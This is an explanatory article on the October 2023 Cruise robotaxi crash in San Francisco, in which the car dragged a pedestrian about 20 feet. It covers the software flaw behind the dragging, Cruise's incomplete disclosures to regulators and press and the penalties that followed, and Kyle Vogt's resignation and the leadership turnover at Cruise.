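# Kyle Vogt's resignation as chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise in November 2023

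## What happened on October 2, 2023, and why did the car drag the pedestrian?

Kyle Vogt, co-founder and chief executive of the driverless-taxi company Cruise, resigned on November 19, 2023. Seven weeks earlier, one of Cruise's cars had run over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Vogt and Dan Kan, later the company's chief product officer, had started Cruise there in 2013. General Motors bought it in 2016 and owned about 79 percent of it at the time of the crash, though Cruise largely ran its own affairs. Cruise began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a driver in September 2021 and charging them in June 2022.

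Most of the public evidence about the crash comes from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report for Cruise and General Motors, and its appendix is a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Both firms were working for Cruise, whose conduct was in question, and the public copy of Exponent's analysis has whole pages blacked out.

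Three agencies regulated Cruise's cars. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether the company could test and deploy them without a driver. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided whether they could carry passengers and whether Cruise could charge fares. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, collected crash reports and oversaw recalls.

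The city of San Francisco had no authority over the service, and by the summer of 2023 its emergency crews had complained dozens of times about driverless cars blocking roads and getting in their way. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the CPUC widened permission for paid rides that August despite the complaints. A week later a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire truck with its lights and siren on, and the two collided. The DMV then limited how many cars Cruise could run.

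### The crash

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise car, a converted Chevrolet Bolt, was waiting at a red light at 5th and Market Streets. It was in the right-hand of two lanes, and nobody was continuously supervising it remotely. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver waited on its left. The light turned green and both cars pulled away. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

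She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because traffic coming the other way blocked her path. In the video she appears to be waving or signaling, possibly at that traffic, and she does not seem to look toward the Nissan. The Nissan hit her without braking. She went onto the hood, tumbled over the roof and fell into the right-hand lane, where the Cruise car hit her and ran over her with its left front wheel.

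The Cruise car stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, with the woman still underneath, it began what Cruise called a pullover maneuver, a programmed move out of traffic. It traveled about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped with its left rear tire on her legs. The Nissan's driver had fled and was still at large as of mid-2024, Koopman wrote.

Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's recordings. The first two speeds in the table below come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, where Koopman (2024) read them off Exponent's graph.

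| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
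| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The pullover maneuver begins | rises to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop | 0 |

A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash, and firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free her. The fire department reported "multiple traumatic injuries," and Fortune (2023) described her as critically injured. She had left the hospital by May 2024, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported, citing a hospital representative. Claims Journal (2024), citing one unnamed person, reported that Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million. The authorities did not release her name.

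It is not certain how much of the pedestrian's harm came from the dragging. The DMV's later order said that the maneuver increased the risk of further injury and "may have caused" it, while Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse.

The San Francisco police cited both the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations, and concluded that the driver was "most at fault." The driver's violations were failing to yield to a pedestrian and hit-and-run. That finding concerns how the crash began, and as Koopman points out, the Nissan's driver had no part in what the Cruise car did after it first stopped.

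### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose among several responses based on what the car had hit, on which side, and how severe the collision seemed. In the most serious cases, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. In milder ones, it was supposed to pull over out of traffic.

The software had tracked the woman correctly for about 35 seconds, from before she reached the intersection until the Nissan struck her. After that its tracking became patchy, and it last identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. It also lost track of her position, which was the problem. According to Exponent, losing the label did not affect what came next, because in a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle or other large object as a person.

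The software determined which side of the car had been hit by checking where it had tracked nearby objects just before the impact. By then the woman was on the ground, so close to the car that its lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) could detect only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, and recorded a side impact. It ranked side impacts as less severe than frontal ones and was programmed to pull over after less severe impacts. Exponent identified the misclassification of the impact as the root cause of the dragging.

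The map also had an error. The car was already in the outermost lane, where this kind of pullover is meant to end, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot and drove on. Exponent counts the map error as a contributing factor and says that with a correct map, the car might well have stayed still, even though the software had placed the impact on the wrong side.

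The woman's feet and lower legs were visible in the car's left side camera from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. In a later settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise accepted that its system did not detect that a pedestrian was underneath the car, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

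Exponent found no broken sensor, no failed computer and no software fault in the narrow sense. The car dragged the pedestrian because of how its system was designed. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise had a remote assistance center in Arizona, whose staff helped when a car's software was uncertain how to proceed. The car requested help but did not wait for an answer, and it was already pulling over when the operators connected, within about five seconds. Koopman argues that a car that may have hit a person should stay put until a human has looked. He suspects that Cruise favored quick pullovers because its stranded cars had drawn so much criticism for blocking traffic. The public parts of the company's reports neither confirm nor rule out that motive.

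Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop. It stopped after 20 feet because the woman's body was resisting its motion and the wheels began to turn at different speeds. By 5.8 seconds after impact, the left rear wheel's rotation differed so much from the others' that the software put the car into a "degraded state," a mode for cars with a fault, and began to stop it. The car took three more seconds to stop. Exponent calls this an "immediate" stop, a description Koopman disputes. According to Luu's detailed published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise's engineers explained the next day that the system had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. The car therefore stopped because of a false alarm about a sensor, not because the software had detected a person underneath.

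### Whether the car could have avoided hitting her

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have stopped before the first impact only by sending a braking command the moment the woman landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car was then 21.5 feet from the point of impact and moving at 18.4 mph. It sent the command 0.25 seconds before impact, after it had covered more than 14 of those feet while still gaining speed. Because brakes take a moment to work, the car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph over the remaining 7 feet or so, which reduced the energy of the impact by about 5 percent.

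No human would have done better from that starting point. Exponent puts a driver's reaction time at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, even for a hazard the driver expects. Koopman accepts that a computer also needs some time to react, and that a car that brakes for every possible hazard will often brake unnecessarily. But he argues that half a second is slow for a machine whose makers advertise its reflexes, and that even a slightly faster response would probably have hurt the pedestrian less. Exponent agrees that earlier braking might have reduced the force of the impact, but did not calculate by how much.

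The argument that the Cruise car could not have avoided hitting the woman is weaker if the time is counted from when the Nissan hit her. That happened 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, a few feet away and in view of the Cruise car's cameras. Exponent still concluded that the second impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first. It also thought a reasonable human driver would likely have hit her, since people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to a surprise at night.

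That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline of 0.78 seconds before impact. If the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision in the same half second, it would have started braking about 2.4 seconds before impact, roughly three times the margin it needed. A person at the fast end of Exponent's range would have started with 0.9 seconds left, which is just enough. Many drivers would have been slower, or would have missed the collision because of glare or the windshield pillar. This arithmetic is rough, but it suggests that the impact was close to unavoidable only for a car that did not react to the collision in the next lane.

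Cruise's car ignored the danger to the pedestrian, which is Koopman's main criticism of its driving. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. But the software compared those paths only with the Cruise car's own route, not with each other. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car held its speed for about a second and then gently sped up.

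Koopman also objects to the car's earlier acceleration. It sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the car had been going slower, it would have been farther back when she fell.

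Cruise's answer appears mostly in internal messages and notes that Quinn Emanuel collected. Employees called the idea of planning for such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical." They argued that the woman had been well clear of the Cruise car's lane, and that nobody could reasonably expect another car to hit her and throw her back into it. Koopman replies that pedestrians do get knocked into neighboring lanes, and that designers can make the car slow down even if they can't predict where a person will land.

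Koopman had only the same redacted documents as everyone else, so he can't show exactly how an earlier response would have turned out. Still, his point about the Nissan seems sound because it doesn't depend on foresight. The collision had already happened on camera by then. Exponent partly agrees with him, listing as a contributing factor the software's failure to anticipate that the woman might end up back in the car's lane.

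### The recall

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on October 26, two days after the DMV suspended its permits in a dispute over what the company had disclosed about the dragging. On November 2 it filed its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) with NHTSA. The recall covered all 950 driving systems that ran the driverless version of Cruise's collision-detection software. Cruise and General Motors owned all the cars, so nobody had to bring one in.

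Cruise said a defect in its software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still. This could happen if the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path, though Cruise expected a crash with a risk of serious injury to recur only once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise updated the collision-detection software and wrote that, with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on October 2. The company had already installed the update on the test cars that still ran with human supervisors, and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before those cars returned to the road.

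Cruise did not explain in the filing how the new version would distinguish a frontal impact from a side one. The recall covered only what a car does after it hits something, not the acceleration toward the crosswalk or the failure to respond to the Nissan's collision.

NHTSA opened a broader investigation on October 16 into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. In its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency counted 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five ended in a collision, three of them with injuries, and the car tried to avoid the person in all five. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise no longer had driverless systems on public roads. It did not say whether the cars had been careful enough.

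## What did Cruise tell regulators and the press, and did it withhold the video?

California suspended Cruise's permits partly because of what its car did and partly because of what its staff told the authorities afterward. The fullest account of the staff's conduct is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which took on the work on October 25, 2023, the day after the suspension. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including emails and workplace chat messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

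The law firm hired to investigate Cruise's conduct did not interview any regulators. Where Cruise's staff and an official disagree about a meeting, the firm had only the staff's memories and written records from the time. It also did not interview two remote assistance operators who, according to Cruise's earlier notes, had noticed bumps or seen the car pulling over. A forensic search of the computer that played the video could not establish which version the DMV saw. The firm was still reviewing documents and said its conclusions could change. But it was hard on its paying clients and quoted messages that embarrass them. Its account is more reliable on what people wrote than on what they intended.

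### The first night

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the whole crash. The fire department's news release described a woman pinned under an autonomous vehicle and left out the Nissan. Cruise's staff knew the stories were wrong because within about three minutes the car had sent them a video of the Nissan hitting her. One government affairs executive wrote that night, "We are under siege," and correcting the story soon took up nearly all the staff's attention.

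Vogt joined the company's online "war room" around midnight. At a meeting that began at 12:15 a.m., he chose which part of the video the press should see. Attendees told Quinn Emanuel that he wanted to show only the four seconds in which the Nissan hits the woman, to avoid showing her injuries. He also said that "nothing would be shared or done" with the media without his approval. He and the head of communications, Aaron McLear, heavily edited the press statement that went out at 12:53 a.m., according to Luu's notes on the report.

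At 1:06 a.m. Vogt sent his four-second clip to the chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, and the head of government affairs, David Estrada. Estrada wanted to open the meetings with regulators with it. Two colleagues argued for the most complete video they had. By morning Cruise had six versions:

| Length | When Cruise had it | What it shows | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 9:29 p.m. | The moments just after the collision | Remote assistance |
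| 14 seconds, nine cameras | 9:32 p.m. | Both cars hitting her, but not the dragging | Police |
| 21 seconds (the media video) | 10:04 p.m. | A slowed version that stops before the Cruise car hits her | Journalists |
| 4 seconds, one camera | 1:06 a.m. | Only the Nissan hitting her | No regulator, as far as Quinn Emanuel could find |
| 12 seconds, nine cameras | 3:21 a.m. | The Nissan hitting her and her landing in front of the Cruise car | No regulator, as far as Quinn Emanuel could find |
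| 45 seconds, nine cameras (the full video) | Ready at 2:14 a.m., posted at 6:28 a.m. | Both impacts and the dragging | See below |

Vogt's clip is poor evidence that he meant to hide the dragging, because Cruise's leaders do not appear to have known about it yet. However, a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car's final position. The photographs were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m.

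### The morning of October 3

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted to the 77 employees in the war room's chat channel that the car had stopped and then driven another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car at the time, and Wood answered, "I believe so."

More than 100 people, including Dan Kan, attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m. where staff discussed the car's movement. At 6:25 the chief operating officer, Gil West, messaged Vogt and other senior leaders about the movement but did not mention the woman under the car. According to Luu's transcript of the exchange, Vogt replied by suggesting a simulation of what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful."

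Three minutes later, Cruise's staff got the full video. It had been ready for four hours, but the system alerted them only after uploading all of the car's data.

The senior leadership team met at 6:45. Vogt, McLear and others discussed whether to correct the press statement and decided not to. One participant said this was because Cruise would lose credibility if it edited something it had already agreed on. An employee wrote afterward that the leaders were inclined not to share more "unless we're backed into a corner."

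Communications staff kept showing reporters the media video that day and telling them, on background, that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." The people who drafted that line just after midnight did not know it was misleading, but senior members of the team knew by mid-morning. CNBC, ABC News and others still published versions of it. Cruise stopped using the line on October 13, after a lawyer objected.

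McLear thought Cruise owed regulators the facts but had "no obligation to share anything with the press." Cruise's leaders knew the car had dragged the woman and decided not to tell the press. On October 5 a Forbes reporter asked whether the car had dragged her 20 feet, as a city politician had told him. Cruise chose not to answer, and Forbes published the claim the next day. Quinn Emanuel called the company's treatment of the media "untrue and inappropriate." The firm's finding about intent, discussed below, concerns only regulators.

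### The briefings

Cruise planned to play the full video for regulators and wait for questions. Staff preparing for NHTSA at 9:05 a.m. chose the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball." Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said they would have to explain it. They had an answer ready in case NHTSA asked.

Wood played the video from his home computer, over a bad connection. The mayor's transportation adviser saw it first, probably at 10:05. Quinn Emanuel also gives the time as 9:05, but Wood was preparing for the NHTSA meeting then. A Cruise executive recalled that the adviser noticed the car move again but did not ask about the dragging, which nobody from Cruise brought up.

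During NHTSA's 10:30 briefing, the video kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants said that Wood also paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. An official asked whether the sensors and remote staff could detect a trapped pedestrian, and Wood said yes. Someone then remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath, though accounts differ on whether Wood or the official said it first. The remark probably referred to the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had already moved with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m.

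The DMV's briefing began at 11:30. That morning, Estrada had emailed the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, a summary of the crash that left out the dragging. Most of the Cruise participants who remembered the video said that Wood played the full version, with interruptions. DMV officials say the footage ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise participant agreed. The officials' account rules out the 4-second and 12-second clips, which end before the Cruise car hits the pedestrian, but it would fit the 14-second video or a full video that froze. Quinn Emanuel thought the full video more likely, but called the question "beside the point" because nobody told the DMV about the dragging.

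It is harder to blame a bad connection for the fact that nobody called either agency back that day to explain. Just after the meeting, Fenrick wrote to a colleague, in a message Luu transcribes, that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian." She described this as a concern. Other employees later recalled hearing relief, and one participant reportedly said Cruise was "kind of lucky they didn't ask."

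At 12:40 p.m. engineers showed the leadership team a chart of the car's movement and asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify grounding it, and the driverless cars stayed on California's roads for three more weeks. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case" and said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet.

The day's last briefing, at 3:30 p.m., was for San Francisco's transportation agency, police and fire department. This time the video played properly. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved, and the group watched the video again, as many as six times. "This car moves with the woman underneath it, is that what we are seeing?" one official asked. Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the Cruise employees were seeing the full video for the first time, and one compared the car's restart to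 a "jolt of lightning."

This meeting is good evidence for Cruise's claim that it was not hiding the footage, because its government affairs staff showed the video to the transportation agency even though they regarded the agency as an adversary likely to leak. But the meeting also makes it hard to believe that the DMV saw the dragging clearly and failed to react.

| Audience | When it got the full video | When Cruise first acknowledged the dragging to it |
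|---|---|---|
| City agencies | October 3, on screen | October 3, when asked |
| NHTSA | October 3, a copy | November 2, in the recall filing |
| DMV | Disputed on October 3; a copy on October 13 | October 16, when asked |
| CPUC | October 19, a copy | October 24, in a public blog post |
| Press | Not shown | October 24, in the same post |

### The suspension and Vogt's appeal

On October 10, the DMV asked for a longer, nine-camera video. Three days later, Cruise showed the agency a nine-minute recording from six cameras, which left out the low front views that best showed the impact and the pullover maneuver. An official objected that this was not what they had seen before and asked for "the 9 camera view." The objection does not prove the DMV had already seen the full video, because the 12-second and 14-second versions also had nine cameras. Cruise uploaded the full video that day.

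On October 16, officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol accused Cruise of misleading them. That evening Jose Alvarado, a Cruise manager, wrote about a private call he had since had with a DMV official. By Alvarado's account, the official said he believed Cruise had shown the same video, but that officials had missed the end because nobody went over it.

Before the suspension, the government affairs executive who had attended the October 16 meeting traveled to Tokyo with Vogt and, by her account, told him about the trouble. On the morning of October 24, he joined Estrada's call to Gordon, a move he described as a "Hail Mary." He asked whether the DMV really wanted to suspend a permit over a crash that a human had started, and said he had been committed to improving driver safety since he was 13. He insisted that Cruise had shown the full video. Estrada said he also took responsibility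 for the company not giving the second movement proper attention.

The DMV issued the order at 10:28 a.m. It relied on two parts of California's regulations:

- **Section 227.42(c)** requires an immediate suspension when a company's practices make one necessary for public safety. The DMV doubted that Cruise's cars could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians.
- **Section 227.42(b)(5)** covers acts or omissions that make a company's testing an unreasonable risk to the public. The DMV said that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover maneuver on October 3, and that it learned of the movement from another agency.

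Neither ground depended on which video Wood played, and the first was unrelated to the briefing. Cruise could still test cars with human safety drivers. To get its driverless permits back, it had to show that it had fixed the problems and explain why it had not shared complete data at the start.

Twenty-one minutes later, Vogt published a blog post about the crash. The post acknowledged that the car had pulled the woman forward about 20 feet, but devoted more space to the Nissan's driver and to simulations in which a Cruise car in the Nissan's place avoided her. It also said Cruise had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, "including the full video."

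After the order, Vogt wrote to Bleich that he was struggling with the fact that the government affairs team had not volunteered the second movement. "A bad judgement call must have been made," he wrote, and he wanted to know how. The message suggests that he had not told the team to withhold it. But he had known about the movement since early on October 3, and that afternoon he attended an internal debriefing on the DMV meeting, according to a footnote in the report. The footnote does not record what he heard. Quinn Emanuel faulted Vogt, West and Bleich for not taking charge of the response, and called it inexplicable that Vogt and West disbanded the crisis team within a day.

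### The dispute with the CPUC

Alvarado called Ashlyn Kong, a CPUC analyst, at about 12:30 p.m. on October 3. In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong (2023) states under penalty of perjury that he told her the car had stopped immediately, did not mention the pullover maneuver, and did not offer her video. Alvarado told Quinn Emanuel that he offered the video and she declined. A colleague's comment from October 10, before the dispute began, supports his account, though the colleague may only have been repeating what he told her. Both sides agree that he did not mention the dragging.

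The CPUC requested information on October 5, and Cruise replied on October 19, the deadline. Cruise attached the full video, but in its written answer it described the car pulling out of the lane without mentioning that the woman was underneath. A second analyst, Dilgassa (2023), declared that Cruise had not offered her any video before then.

In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), a commissioner and a judge accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days and then misleading the public with its blog post. They pointed out that omitting essential facts can break the commission's rule against misleading it, even if the company didn't intend to mislead.

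Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. In a later California Public Utilities Commission ruling, Judge Robert Mason asked why the company should not pay $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days. Cruise's president, Craig Glidden, immediately agreed to that figure at a hearing, Local News Matters reported. The commission approved the settlement on June 20, 2024 (Chiem, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*, 2024). San Francisco's transportation agency had wanted an independent investigation. The commission declined and relied on the report Cruise had paid for (SFist, *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident*, 2024).

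### The false report to NHTSA

Companies running driverless cars must report certain crashes to NHTSA within a day and update the report on the tenth day. NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form. Cruise filed its first report at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, about an hour after sending the full video, and left out the dragging.

A paralegal wrote the first report and told Quinn Emanuel that he had not known about the dragging. Luu's notes record that Fenrick and the communications director approved his draft. Colleagues suggested edits, including changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian," but nobody discussed adding the car's second movement. On October 11, five days after the Forbes article, the paralegal filed the second report, which gave the same account and stated that there were no updates. Cruise corrected the record on November 3, after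 General Motors pressed it to do so.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024. The agency asserted in its *Consent Order* that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports. Cruise also amended reports on four other, low-speed crashes to add missing details about its system's role, so its incomplete reporting extended beyond the October 2 crash. It agreed to regular safety reports and quarterly meetings for two years, which NHTSA could extend by a third year, according to ABC News' *NHTSA*.

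In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced that Cruise had admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors filed the charge but agreed not to pursue it if Cruise kept to the terms for three years.

### Can both findings on intent be right?

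Ten months before that admission, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees tried to mislead regulators. The finding and the admission mostly concern different acts. The criminal charge was about the written report. On the video briefing, prosecutors largely agreed with Quinn Emanuel that employees tried to show NHTSA the dragging but technical problems interfered. When Cruise published the law firm's report, it summarized the finding on intent as applying only to the "oral briefings on October 3." Read that way, the finding is compatible with the later admission.

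Quinn Emanuel's wording was broader, however. The firm referred to misleading regulators about the accident in general, and it attributed the omissions in the written reports to poor supervision and a misreading of the rules. If the finding covers those reports too, it is hard to reconcile with what Cruise later admitted. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because the firm reported a lack of proof in January, before the admission, and an intent to "influence" an investigation is broader than an intent to deceive. But after November 2024, nobody could fairly cite the firm's conclusion as clearing Cruise of intent altogether.

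The best argument against a cover-up is still that Cruise sent NHTSA the video that afternoon just before the written report, so it could hardly have expected to conceal the dragging from the agency. But it could have hoped that a report centered on the Nissan would shape how NHTSA saw the crash. Prosecutors did not identify in their announcement whose intent Cruise was admitting to, and Cruise made the admission as part of a deal that spared it a trial. Neither the prosecutors in that announcement nor Quinn Emanuel in its account of the drafting said that Vogt wrote or approved the false report.

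## Why did Vogt and Dan Kan leave, and what became of Cruise?

On the morning of October 24, General Motors chief executive Mary Barra told Wall Street analysts that Cruise had "tremendous opportunity to grow and expand." Within hours, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Vogt resigned 26 days later without saying why.

### From the suspension to the resignation

Cruise and General Motors hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension, and Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide the day after that. In November it stopped running cars with human drivers too, according to The Hill's *Cruise CEO resigns after self-driving fleet pulled*. It also laid off contract workers who cleaned, charged and serviced the cars, and suspended production of the Origin, a van-like robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. In mid-September, Vogt had told investors that the Origin was "days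 away" from regulatory approval, according to Hope (2023) in *Cruise CEO Resigns From GM's Self-Driving Company*.

Cruise was already losing a lot of money. General Motors had lost about $1.9 billion on the company in the first nine months of 2023 and more than $8 billion since 2017, according to *Kyle Vogt resigns from robotaxi company Cruise* (Wessling, 2023).

Cruise's board met on November 13. The next day it appointed Craig Glidden, General Motors' general counsel, as Cruise's chief administrative officer, Bensinger (2023) reported for Reuters in *CEO of GM's Cruise robo-taxi unit resigns amid US safety review*. The board also decided to hire an outside expert to assess Cruise's safety operations and culture. The company planned to hire a permanent chief safety officer as well, according to James (2023) in *Kyle Vogt resigns as CEO of Cruise*.

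After earlier trouble at Cruise, including a software bug that stalled about a dozen cars at one intersection, Glidden and other General Motors executives had asked whether the company's processes were robust enough. Vogt dismissed their concerns, according to unnamed people cited by Welch (2024) in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle that saw CEO*. Two of Welch's sources also said Vogt told his staff that Cruise had to stand up to regulators the way Tesla's Elon Musk does.

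On November 16, Cruise angered its employees by canceling that quarter's share sale. Cruise was not listed on a stock exchange, so staff relied on these sales to turn their shares into cash. Some faced large tax bills on shares they had received in October at a much higher valuation. Two days later Vogt promised staff a limited new sale in an email obtained by Bensinger and Jin (2023). "I am sorry we have veered off course under my leadership," he wrote. He took responsibility for Cruise's situation and said its approach to regulators, the press and the public "must improve."

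He resigned the next day, Sunday, November 19. He told staff by email, "I have resigned from my position." In posts on X, he thanked his colleagues, cited more than 250,000 driverless rides and predicted "a great future" for Cruise. He also wrote that "the status quo on our roads sucks" and that he planned to spend time with his family and explore new ideas.

The posts did not mention the injured woman, the suspension or the recall. Hetzner (2023), in *GM boss Mary Barra's high-tech bet unraveling after Kyle Vogt departs as*, thought Vogt had "scrupulously" avoided mentioning the crash. Vogt's apology the day before comes closer to an explanation, but he sent it only to staff, and in the passages Reuters published he does not identify any decision he regretted.

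### Whether General Motors forced Vogt out

General Motors had the power to remove Vogt. It owned about four-fifths of Cruise, and Barra had chaired Cruise's board since 2018. By May 2024, General Motors executives held four of the board's seven seats, according to Mathews (2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to*).

Vogt had replaced Dan Ammann, a former president of General Motors who had run Cruise since 2019. Ammann left at the end of 2021 over a dispute with Barra about when Cruise should sell shares to the public. Vogt became interim chief executive, then took the job permanently in February 2022. Mathews confirmed the dispute but did not report whether Barra dismissed Ammann.

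It is not publicly known whether anyone asked Vogt to resign. Bensinger reported that Barra told employees on November 20 that Vogt had left of his own accord. An unnamed source told Reuters that Vogt had informed the board of his decision on Sunday, November 19. Cruise said in a statement that the board had "accepted" his resignation. Companies often describe forced departures in the same way, so these accounts do not rule one out.

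There are also signs that Vogt was under pressure to leave. He resigned five days after the board placed a General Motors lawyer in his management team. By then, the law firm Quinn Emanuel had been working for both companies for more than three weeks. In its report, which Cruise later filed, the firm wrote that it briefed both boards during its review and recommended, among other things, evaluating the effectiveness of Cruise's senior leaders. But it did not date that recommendation, so the directors may have heard it only after Vogt left.

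In her meeting with staff, Barra called the founders' departures an "opportunity to start our rebuilding," according to a recording that Forbes obtained and SiliconANGLE's *Storms hit Cruise as co-founder Dan Kan quits following resignation of CEO* (2023) described. The remark suggests she was not sorry to see them go, but it does not suggest that she arranged their departures. Vogt declined to comment to Mathews and did not answer Welch. The evidence indicates that he resigned under pressure, but not that General Motors fired him.

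### Dan Kan's departure

Kan resigned as chief product officer on Monday, November 20, the day after Vogt. He told staff in a Slack message, recalling that Cruise had been giving 10,000 rides a week and adding, "I know Cruise will achieve that again soon." Neither he nor the company gave a reason, and he did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Kan attended the 6:00 a.m. meeting on October 3 where staff discussed the dragging, so he probably knew about it before Cruise briefed any regulator. Quinn Emanuel does not name him in the findings and recommendations of the report that Cruise filed. It singles out Vogt, West and Bleich, but also criticizes senior leadership as a group, which could include Kan as chief product officer.

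Quinn Emanuel counted 11 departures among employees "involved directly or indirectly" with the briefings to regulators. Cruise dismissed nine people in December, and adding the two founders would make 11. But the firm did not list the names, so the match may be a coincidence. Nothing public connects Kan with a decision to withhold information.

### The successors and the dismissals

Cruise had no chief executive for the next seven months. Glidden and Mo Elshenawy, the head of engineering, ran it as co-presidents, and Elshenawy also became chief technology officer. Jon McNeill, a General Motors director who had been president of Tesla and chief operating officer of Lyft, became vice chairman of Cruise's board under Barra. On the Monday after Vogt left, employees brought a long list of questions to a meeting with General Motors executives, who "shared nothing of substance," one listener told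 Reuters.

On December 13, Cruise announced that nine more people were leaving, including Gil West, the chief operating officer, Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, and two heads of government affairs, David Estrada and Prashanthi Raman. Cruise avoided calling these dismissals, saying in a memo that "nine individuals departed Cruise" after an initial analysis of the crash and the company's response (quoted in The Verge Today, *Cruise av confirms nine leaders dismissed as its safety investigation continues*, 2023).

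That wording may be why accounts of West's exit differ. Lynch (2023), in *Cruise jettisons 9 more executives as the fallout widens from a robotaxi*, reported that Cruise had dismissed all nine, including West, and Welch later wrote that Cruise "fired nine executives." The memo also said that Cruise needed new leadership. Dismissal is therefore the better-supported description, even if West formally resigned.

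Cruise announced the next day that it would cut 24 percent of its staff, about 900 people. It had 2,800 employees in January 2024 (Pasricha 2024, *Cruise*). General Motors cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion, and Cruise began paying staff only in cash instead of partly in stock. A former employee told Mathews that General Motors offered to buy their shares at $11 to $12 each in early 2024, down from around $25 at the end of 2023.

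The new managers also changed who decided when cars could go on the road. Steve Kenner, the chief safety officer hired from outside in early 2024, could veto any expansion, even of cars with human drivers. One person who had worked at Cruise told Mathews that under Vogt, "deployment decisions were basically being made on the fly at night." The same person recalled an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023. Another former employee said the cars were "thoroughly tested" before the 2022 launch, but a third said staff had warned that they were not ready.

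In May 2024, Cruise announced that it would test self-driving cars in Phoenix with people behind the wheel. In June, it hired Marc Whitten, a former Amazon and Microsoft executive, as chief executive. Fortune (2024) noted that on the same day Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service to everyone in San Francisco, where its waiting list had reached 300,000 people.

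### General Motors gives up robotaxis

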